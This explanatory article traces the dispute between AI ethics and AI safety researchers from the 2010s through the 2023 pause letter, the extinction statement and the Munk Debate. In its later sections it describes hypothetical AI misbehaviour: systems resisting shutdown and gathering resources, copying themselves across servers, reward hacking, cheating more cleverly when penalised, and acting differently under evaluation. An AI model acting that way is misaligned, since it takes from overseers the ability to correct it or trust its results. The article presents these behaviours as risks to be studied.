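# Disagreement among AI engineers over which risks come first, and the public debate after ChatGPT

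## What AI engineers disagreed about before ChatGPT

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers to work on first. Some give priority to harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud and false information, and others to catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, including human extinction. The disagreement developed in research papers and at conferences during the 2010s. A much wider public joined in after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

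Suppose two engineers at one company have money for only one project. The first wants to audit the software that ranks job applicants. She would give it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, count how often the scores differ, and then fix the software or withdraw it. The second wants to study whether people could keep control of a system far more capable than today's, for instance whether it would let its operators switch it off. Each can accept that the other's problem is real. The first can point to applicants who lost interviews this month, while the second can answer that if control fails, nobody may get the chance to fix anything. They disagree about how likely that failure is, how soon it could happen, and whether research done now would help.

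"Engineer" here loosely means anyone who designs, trains, deploys or studies AI systems at a company, university or public body. Some of the best-known participants in the dispute trained as philosophers or linguists.

### The terms, and why people dispute them

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do: discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, false information and exploited labour. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which AI ends humanity or permanently removes its control over its future. A person's "P(doom)" is the probability they give for that outcome. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or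 users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Researchers who work mainly on alignment, loss of control and other catastrophic risks are usually called "the safety community", and those who work mainly on fairness, accountability and present harms are called "the ethics community". Both names are misleading. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. Reserving "ethics" for the second group overlooks that concern for people in the distant future is itself a position in moral philosophy. They add that "alignment" can be a euphemism when the thing out of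 alignment is someone's credit score or criminal record.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading. Bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is inaccurate, and it can suggest that people who care about them are short-sighted. "Long-term" makes the people who use it sound far-sighted, and the harms it refers to may arrive within a decade. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to drop both labels because those harms may come so soon. He notes that as late as 2020 the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that many estimates have since shrunk to single-digit years. Häggström is a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, and people who doubt the shorter forecasts will find his reason less persuasive.

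In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no agreed boundary for the field of AI safety. They observed that people in the field often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal, even while defining safety as the prevention of harm from AI. Where the boundary falls affects who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach policymakers.

### Two research traditions

Fairness researchers study systems already in use and ask who suffers from their errors. Bristow and colleagues trace the field to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini published a landmark study of facial recognition in 2018. According to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, the software in that study misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time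 and was almost always right about white men. Researchers in this tradition break results down by group because a single accuracy figure for the whole population would hide such a gap. The field has its own conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), and since the late 2010s a second, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

The safety tradition began with arguments about hypothetical machines. The reading list in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda, opens with I. J. Good's 1966 speculations about an "ultraintelligent machine". It then lists work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and "The superintelligent will", an essay by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their reasoning, which Bostrom set out at length in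 his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, rests on two claims. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable machine need not share human values. The second is that almost any goal gives such a machine reason to stay switched on and gather resources, so it could resist people trying to correct it.

In January 2015, AI safety researchers and mainstream computer scientists signed the same open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, published it after a conference in Puerto Rico. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre whose founders were among them. The count later passed 11,000. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015)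 lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the signatories, along with the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI and a public sceptic about superintelligence, signed too. They could all sign because the letter asked for little that anyone would oppose. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Within days, Elon Musk, another signatory, gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

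The agenda attached to the letter was more specific, and its headings already showed the later division. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed "short-term" priorities such as job losses, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. In that section they also warned that automation could widen disparities along lines of race, class and gender. Their "long-term" priorities included systems that would avoid being shut down because they could not finish their tasks once switched off. They justified spending on the long-term priorities by comparing it to home insurance. A household insures against fire without thinking a fire likely, and by the same reasoning the probability of very capable AI need only be more than negligible. The comparison supports a modest budget for long-term work, but it does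 not settle which of the two engineers should get the money if there is only one budget.

A year later a group at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to bring the long-term worries down to experiments. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

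- It knocks over a vase because its reward covers only cleaning (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own camera so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to sort rubbish from lost property when it can seldom ask the owners (scalable oversight, meaning supervision on a limited budget of human attention).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It brings habits from a factory floor into an office, where they are dangerous (distributional shift, a mismatch between training and use).

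Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from what they called the "Futurist Community". They wrote that talk of superintelligent agents was unnecessary for discussing accidents and could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They also declared strong support for work on fairness and privacy, and their own proposals overlapped with fairness research. For example, they proposed trying to build a speech recogniser that stays reliable on accented speech, or at least indicates when its output is uncertain. A fairness researcher could have proposed the same test, and an engineer could describe the facial-recognition failures of 2018 as distributional shift.

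But there was already little goodwill between the fields. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, wrote in the *New York Times* that worries about existential risk were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes this line as typical of the criticism. This is the distraction claim, the view that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

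### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She wrote a critical review of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. These models learn from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next, and ChatGPT would later run on one. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether a language model could be too big. The models were growing fast, and the paper lists one from 2019 with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one from 2021 with 1.6 trillion.

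"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That was an extreme case because the procedure included an automated search through many model designs. A single training run of BERT, a widely used Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper's point about fairness holds even with the smaller figure, because people in the Maldives face rising seas and nobody was building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.

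Bender and colleagues also argued that text from the internet over-represents young people and rich countries, and that collecting more of it does not fix this. If a dataset is too large to document, its users cannot tell which prejudices it contains. The "parrots" of the title refer to the argument that the models handle the form of language without understanding it. Readers supply the meaning themselves and so take the output more seriously than they should. The paper recommended weighing environmental impact and financial cost first, collecting only as much data as a project can document, and looking for research directions other than building larger models.

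Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper before publication, Fortune (2020) reported, but they agree on little else. Platformer published emails from both sides. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks. He said reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he had consulted and said she would otherwise leave, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

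Gebru described a different process in an email she sent to an internal group for women and allies before her exit. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. A manager then ordered her to retract it and would only read her the objections from a confidential document, without saying who had written them. She later said Google had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday, and the company cut off her email account before she returned. By her account in Data Center Dynamics, she had also sent an unpublished message refusing to retract the paper without more discussion and saying she would otherwise resign after a suitable interval. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this conditional promise to leave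 later was a resignation that Google could accept at once. More than 1,400 Google employees joined a protest, and Dean later told staff he was sorry for how he had handled her exit, as NDTV reported.

The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021. Dean had counted four Google colleagues among Gebru's co-authors. The published byline includes "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2022), list Margaret Mitchell and three others as collaborators.

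The affair stayed in the later debate partly as a grievance. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint in the ethics community that companies penalised people who raised present harms and now invest heavily in the safety community's concerns. Many in AI ethics also concluded that a company could not be trusted to publish research critical of its own products. The paper had also taken the position that language models only manipulate the form of language. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to expect a larger model to escape human control, whereas much of the safety community came to see growth in size as the danger.

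### Four questions inside "near-term versus long-term"

Ten months before Gebru left Google, Prunkl and Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, had argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscured what people disagreed about. Each label combines answers to four separate questions, and each answer is a matter of degree. The same risk can be near-term on one question and long-term on another, as three examples show.

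| Dimension | Biased hiring software | Weakening norms of privacy | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Today's systems | Today's systems | Far more advanced systems |
| Impacts: when do the effects fall? | At once | Over decades | When such systems exist, and perhaps for good |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the risk? | Well; auditors can measure it | In part | Poorly; much is speculative |
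| Extremity: how large could the harm be? | Grave for each applicant it wrongs | Society-wide but gradual | Possibly all of humanity |

The problems in the middle column don't fit either camp's label, because current AI causes them but their consequences may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers neglected such problems for that reason, and they placed their own work in that column.

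Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels led people to argue past each other. In 2016 Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't require it to be soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpreted the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as a disagreement over whether work on the problem was already important and feasible. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, expressed the doubt about feasibility by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

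Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the divide might come mainly from the tension between certainty and extremity, because the largest possible harms are also the least understood. Values also matter. Someone who believes the worst-off have first claim on help will probably choose the hiring audit regardless of the forecasts, while someone who gives future generations equal weight may not. Sorting the questions this way can clear up misunderstandings and would let the two engineers say exactly where they differ, but they would still have to share one budget.

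The advice did little to improve relations between the communities. In November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a talk in Texas about his new work on safety at OpenAI. Häggström recounts that Aaronson had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, and had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

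## How the disagreement became public, November 2022 to June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anyone with a web browser talk to a large language model. The biggest technology companies soon changed their plans. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced "a race starts today" when his company put the technology into its Bing search engine. A manager at Google declared a "code red", and the company set up a faster internal review to release AI products sooner. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. Over the next hundred days, researchers who had mostly argued in papers and at conferences began arguing in open letters, in TIME magazine and at a concert hall in Toronto.

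### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or to stop AI research in general.

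The argument for stopping consisted of four questions: whether people should let machines flood their information channels with "propaganda and untruth", automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two concern things people were already starting to do with chatbots, while the other two come from the safety tradition.

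The letter is dated 22 March, but most people first saw it about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers were collecting names under embargo when someone posted the text on social media early. People then added false signatures before the institute had a proper way to check them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, among the fake signatories.

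Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed too, as did several researchers at DeepMind, one of the companies a pause would have affected. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May. Staff at the institute had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

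Reasons for not signing varied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. A blog post, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the plan was aimed mainly at OpenAI, because rivals, many of which employed signatories, could keep improving their models until they matched GPT-4.

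Musk's involvement added to that suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and PC Gamer reported that his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, the largest donation it listed. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, denied that the campaign was about one company and said that Musk had no part in the drafting. The objection about rivals catching up has some force whatever Musk intended, because only OpenAI was thought to have reached the threshold.

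Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected everyone who had signed and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But he expected that if AI developers continued, everyone on Earth would die. He thought people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves, but only with preparation and new scientific insights that nobody had. His remedy, as Futurism quoted it, was to "shut down all the large GPU clusters", the computer farms where companies train their most powerful models. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. The article came up at a White House press briefing.

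### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. This was an odd use of the paper, which denied that language models understand anything. Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major responded on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

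In their reply (DAIR, 2023), they agreed with some of the letter. They also wanted watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021, and objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But they thought these points were overshadowed by fearmongering and hype about imaginary digital minds. They traced the hype to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today, and called it a dangerous ideology. They said the letter did not address three kinds of ongoing harm: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

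| Danger | In the pause letter | In DAIR's reply |
|---|---|---|
| False and synthetic content | First of the four questions; watermarks among the remedies | Already spreading and reproducing oppression; watermarks welcome |
| Work | Machines may take all the jobs | Companies exploit workers, including those traumatised by filtering model outputs, and take artists' work |
| Concentrated power | Unelected tech leaders should not decide alone | A few companies are gaining power and widening inequality |
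| Discrimination | Absent | Includes immigrants facing "digital border walls" |
| Machines that replace people or escape control | Two of the four questions | Hypothetical, and a distraction |

DAIR's criticism of the pause letter was partly wrong. The letter did discuss synthetic media and, to some extent, power. It omitted labour conditions and data theft, as DAIR said, and also discrimination. The two sides disagreed about who was responsible, too. The letter referred to disruptions "that AI will cause" and to giving society time to adapt. Gebru and her colleagues replied that companies cause the disruptions in pursuit of profit and that regulators can stop them. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model design, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. A six-month pause would not achieve any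 of this by itself, because every system already on the market would stay there.

On the same day, the institute published its answers to critics. It called present harms "deeply concerning" and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour and environmental degradation. It cited its support for the European Union's AI Act as evidence that it had worked on such problems. The list is similar to DAIR's, but it appeared after the letter, in a document the signatories had not signed.

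Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring this by the total computation in a training run. Mitchell also objected on more personal grounds, saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, made a complaint that fits neither camp's usual position. She had co-written a paper arguing that existing AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. She told Reuters that AI didn't need human-level intelligence to do that. Tegmark replied to the cited researchers that citing a paper in support of one sentence does not imply that its author backs the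 whole letter. That defence works better for Dori-Hacohen's paper than for "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors rejected the premise of the sentence that cited it.

### What the signatories believed

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, wanted to know whether the people who signed the letter agreed with it. In spring 2023 they emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in one of two online forms. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents.

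Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would bring about a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but signed because the famous names would give the letter public impact. Others hoped to push regulators into acting. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious when their competitors were not.

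Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority of their respondents did not share the apocalyptic view in parts of the letter. Their questionnaires never asked directly about extinction, so this is their summary of what people told them, not a count. A few respondents did put extinction first. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of AI eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build it. Far more talked about job losses, which came up in most interviews, and about fraud, false information, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of outsourced content moderators, one of the concerns that Gebru and her colleagues accused the letter's authors of ignoring.

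Most of those interviewed seem to have shared the letter's fears about propaganda and jobs, while only a few gave priority to its fears about replacement and loss of control. The evidence is thin because the sample is small and self-selected, MIT is over-represented, and the paper was coursework that was not peer-reviewed, although the interviewees did approve how it presented them. It is still enough to show that a signature on the pause letter cannot be taken as support for the view that AI may end humanity. Gebru and her colleagues had written that they were dismayed to see so many computing professionals on the list, but some of those professionals had much the same worries as they did.

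### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, 75, had left Google. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked at Google. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. Unlike Gebru, he left on good terms and at a time he chose.

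Hinton told the newspaper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. His most immediate worry was that false pictures, videos and text would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. He also feared that people would lose jobs and, in the longer term, control over the machines. Reports of his departure focused on the loss of control, but his concerns overlapped heavily with those in the pause letter.

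Four weeks later Hinton signed a much shorter text. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence in place of a long letter so that more people could agree on it. The center said experts still found it hard to speak up about the most extreme risks, and that it wanted to make this easier.

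More than a hundred professors of AI signed, as did Bengio and Russell. So did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rival AI company Anthropic. Altman and Gates, who had not signed the pause letter, could sign this one because it didn't commit them to anything specific. The open letter of 2015 had won wide support by not mentioning extinction, but this time the organisers included it and made no proposals for dealing with it.

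People with very different opinions can sign a sentence that short. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, signed it. Two weeks later he argued on a Canadian podcast that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI, according to the organisers' summary (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue with Bruce Schneier*, 2023). He may have seen no contradiction, since someone can support work on a risk and still think that most talk about it is overblown.

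LeCun did not sign, and neither did the leading critics of the pause letter. Some commentators suspected a public relations exercise, or an attempt by established companies to shape regulation in their own favour. Gebru criticised warnings about AI's agency from "the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, thought the comparison with pandemics made a hypothetical danger seem as credible as a real one. She told the website Ars Technica that this was misdirection, because it drew attention to future risks and away from bias, legal problems and consent.

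Researchers at the FAccT conference published a collective statement in June. They welcomed the growing calls to protect the public and pointed out that their field had anticipated many of the harms years earlier, such as biased algorithms that deny people healthcare. They wrote that tools for designing, auditing and resisting such systems already existed and that policymakers should use them. The statement didn't argue against claims that AI could cause extinction. It argued that governments could act at once on evidence they already had.

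Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had answered part of this criticism when the statement came out. He named systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent risks alongside extinction, and said societies could manage several risks at once. Critics doubted that societies were doing so, though hardly any claimed it was impossible.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June the two sides debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out event at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued in favour. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (no relation to Margaret Mitchell), argued against. A week earlier, according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023), LeCun had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously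 ridiculous".

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) gives the fullest account of the arguments, though von Wendt describes himself as heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark. By his account, the two agreed on nearly everything, including that machines more intelligent than people were possible in the foreseeable future and might seek power. Their opponents, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, agreed on little except their conclusion. LeCun accepted that such machines could be built one day, though important elements were still missing, and was confident that engineers would make them docile. He compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and his main worry about excessive caution was that it would stifle innovation. Mitchell did not expect such machines in the foreseeable future, and only she made the ethics community's argument that talk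 of extinction took attention away from real harms.

Von Wendt also wrote that Bengio had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure was the chance of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no contact with AI safety. Von Wendt was on Bengio's side, but within days he had reported a forecast about AI capabilities as a forecast of disaster.

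Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. They first announced 61 per cent in favour, but a later tally put it at 64. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the result as a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, because the side that gains support wins a Munk debate.

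Both sides could therefore claim some success, but neither learned much from the vote. Nobody knows how many people answered the email, or whether they were typical of the audience, so the swing could easily be noise. Munk Debates (2023) later promoted an article with the claim that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. The figures cannot show this, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The audience had also bought tickets to hear about AI, so it was not a representative sample of the Canadian public, let alone of AI engineers.

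### Why ChatGPT sharpened the dispute

Several things changed at once when ChatGPT came out, and the participants' own accounts support some explanations better than others.

Surprise at what the models could do explains much of why people changed sides. Hinton gave it as his reason. According to von Wendt's summary, Bengio said in Toronto that he had long thought superhuman AI was a distant prospect but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Bengio corrected other parts of the summary but left that one unchanged. Both men had built their careers on neural networks, so it was hard to dismiss them as outsiders. Other researchers' expectations shifted too. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

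But surprise does not explain everyone's reaction. Yudkowsky had been giving similar warnings for many years, and LeCun looked at the same systems as his two fellow prizewinners without becoming alarmed. Bender and Gebru thought fluent output was just what their 2021 paper had taught readers to distrust. People could also be surprised without thinking about extinction. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who had worked on one of the world's biggest automation projects, told Struckman and Kupiec that he had never felt a serious risk to jobs until then.

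The spread of ChatGPT affected everyone in the argument, because harms that researchers had predicted now reached the general public. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), recalled being excited in his early days when a system did something unexpected. "It doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world," he told the two students. The Future of Life Institute and one of the interviewees both cited the recent suicide of a man who had been talking to a chatbot. TIME had reported in January that OpenAI used Kenyan workers on less than $2 an hour, so critics could point to present harm from making the product as well as from using it. To the ethics community, their evidence should have counted most at this point. They saw journalists and officials focus on extinction instead, which partly explains the bitterness of DAIR's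 reply.

Commercial racing was the cause the two camps agreed on most closely. The pause letter describes an "out-of-control race", and Gebru and her colleagues wrote of a profit-driven race towards ever larger models. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, another of the interviewees, thought the companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another enough to slow down. The camps drew different lessons from this. A coordinated pause makes sense if the main problem is that companies cannot stop on their own. Anyone who thinks the main problem is what the companies are already doing to workers, artists and users will want rules that apply now, however fast the companies are racing.

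Demand from the press and officials made the argument louder, although the participants worked hard to create that demand. Several interviewees had signed the letter mainly for publicity, and Perilli thought nothing else could have attracted so much. The institute reported intense media coverage within days, and said that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics. In the same week a US group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The extinction statement appeared two months later, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

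## The case for putting catastrophic risks first

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, have become the best-known advocates of putting catastrophic risks first. They argue that people can notice and repair the damage from most AI harms, but that a few possible harms would kill enormous numbers of people or leave people unable to repair anything, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent these. Prevention may take years of research and lawmaking, so they want the work to start well before the danger arrives.

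All three co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the fullest short version of the case, which has 25 authors and was published in *Science* in May 2024. They and their co-authors wrote that misinformation and discrimination were already evident, and that dealing with present and future risks was "not a question of either/or". Dan Hendrycks had taken the same position when his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

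Bengio and colleagues objected to the balance of effort. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on "safety and ethical use". They did not say how to divide that third, so a company that accepted the whole proposal would still have to decide how much to spend on hiring audits and how much on control research.

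### How people could lose control

The argument for loss of control has five premises:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable, and progress need not stop at the human level.
2. Developers cannot yet specify a system's goals reliably, or verify which goals it has learned.
3. Most goals give a capable system reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources.
4. Competition pushes companies to shorten testing and hand over decisions early.
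5. People could never undo some of the resulting failures.

Bengio and colleagues cited growth in spending and efficiency as evidence of rising capability. Spending on training the leading models was tripling each year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, those rates increase effective computation about tenfold every year. AI had already surpassed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and a company can run millions of copies of one system.

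Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave newer figures in a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a Center for AI Safety test of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. AI systems had completed under 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier and now completed about 40 per cent. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. He thought it could speed up once AI systems do most of the research on their successors. He put the odds of a sustained acceleration at about two in three, and said he had little confidence in the data.

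Problems with an AI system's goals start in training. Developers reward the system for behaviour they can measure, and the measurement usually leaves out part of what they want. The imaginary cleaning robot that switched off its camera, for example, earned its reward without cleaning anything. Training examples also can't cover every situation, so a system may behave well on all of them and pursue a different goal in a new setting.

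Testing can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists, and Bengio and colleagues warned that an advanced system might behave differently when someone is evaluating it. In lectures that appear in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano observes that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly.

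Researchers call the premise about shutdown and resources "instrumental convergence", because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate steps. Suppose a system that is meant to clear a hospital's waiting list has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it keeps running, and the list has a 20 per cent chance of clearing if someone switches the system off. Avoiding shutdown then raises the chance of clearing the list by 70 percentage points. The comparison usually comes out the same way if the goal involves a share price or a research project instead. Money, computing power and spare copies also help with nearly any goal, and so does stopping people from changing the goal. The system only has to be good at finding steps that make its goal more likely, and doesn't need to fear death or be hostile to humans. Bengio and colleagues listed some steps it might find, such as winning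 people's trust, influencing decision-makers and copying itself across servers as computer worms do.

Some goals give a system little or no reason to resist being switched off. This is true if the system gives enough weight to its operators' wishes, or if its task lasts only a minute. But developers would have to build in that deference to operators and check that it had worked, and they face the same difficulty with any other goal.

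Instrumental convergence is probably the most disputed of the five premises. LeCun in effect rejected it in the Toronto debate when he predicted that machines would be docile. Safety researchers are also less united on it than outsiders might expect. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the usual story of a takeover by a misaligned system, and two explicitly rejected it. Two interviewees stressed that only systems with enough agency are dangerous, since a language model on its own has no long-term goals.

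McLean warned against reading these counts as a vote, because not every topic came up in every interview. Everyone he approached took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the counts probably understate the doubt among engineers in general. On the other hand, nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where belief in the takeover story is strongest, was available.

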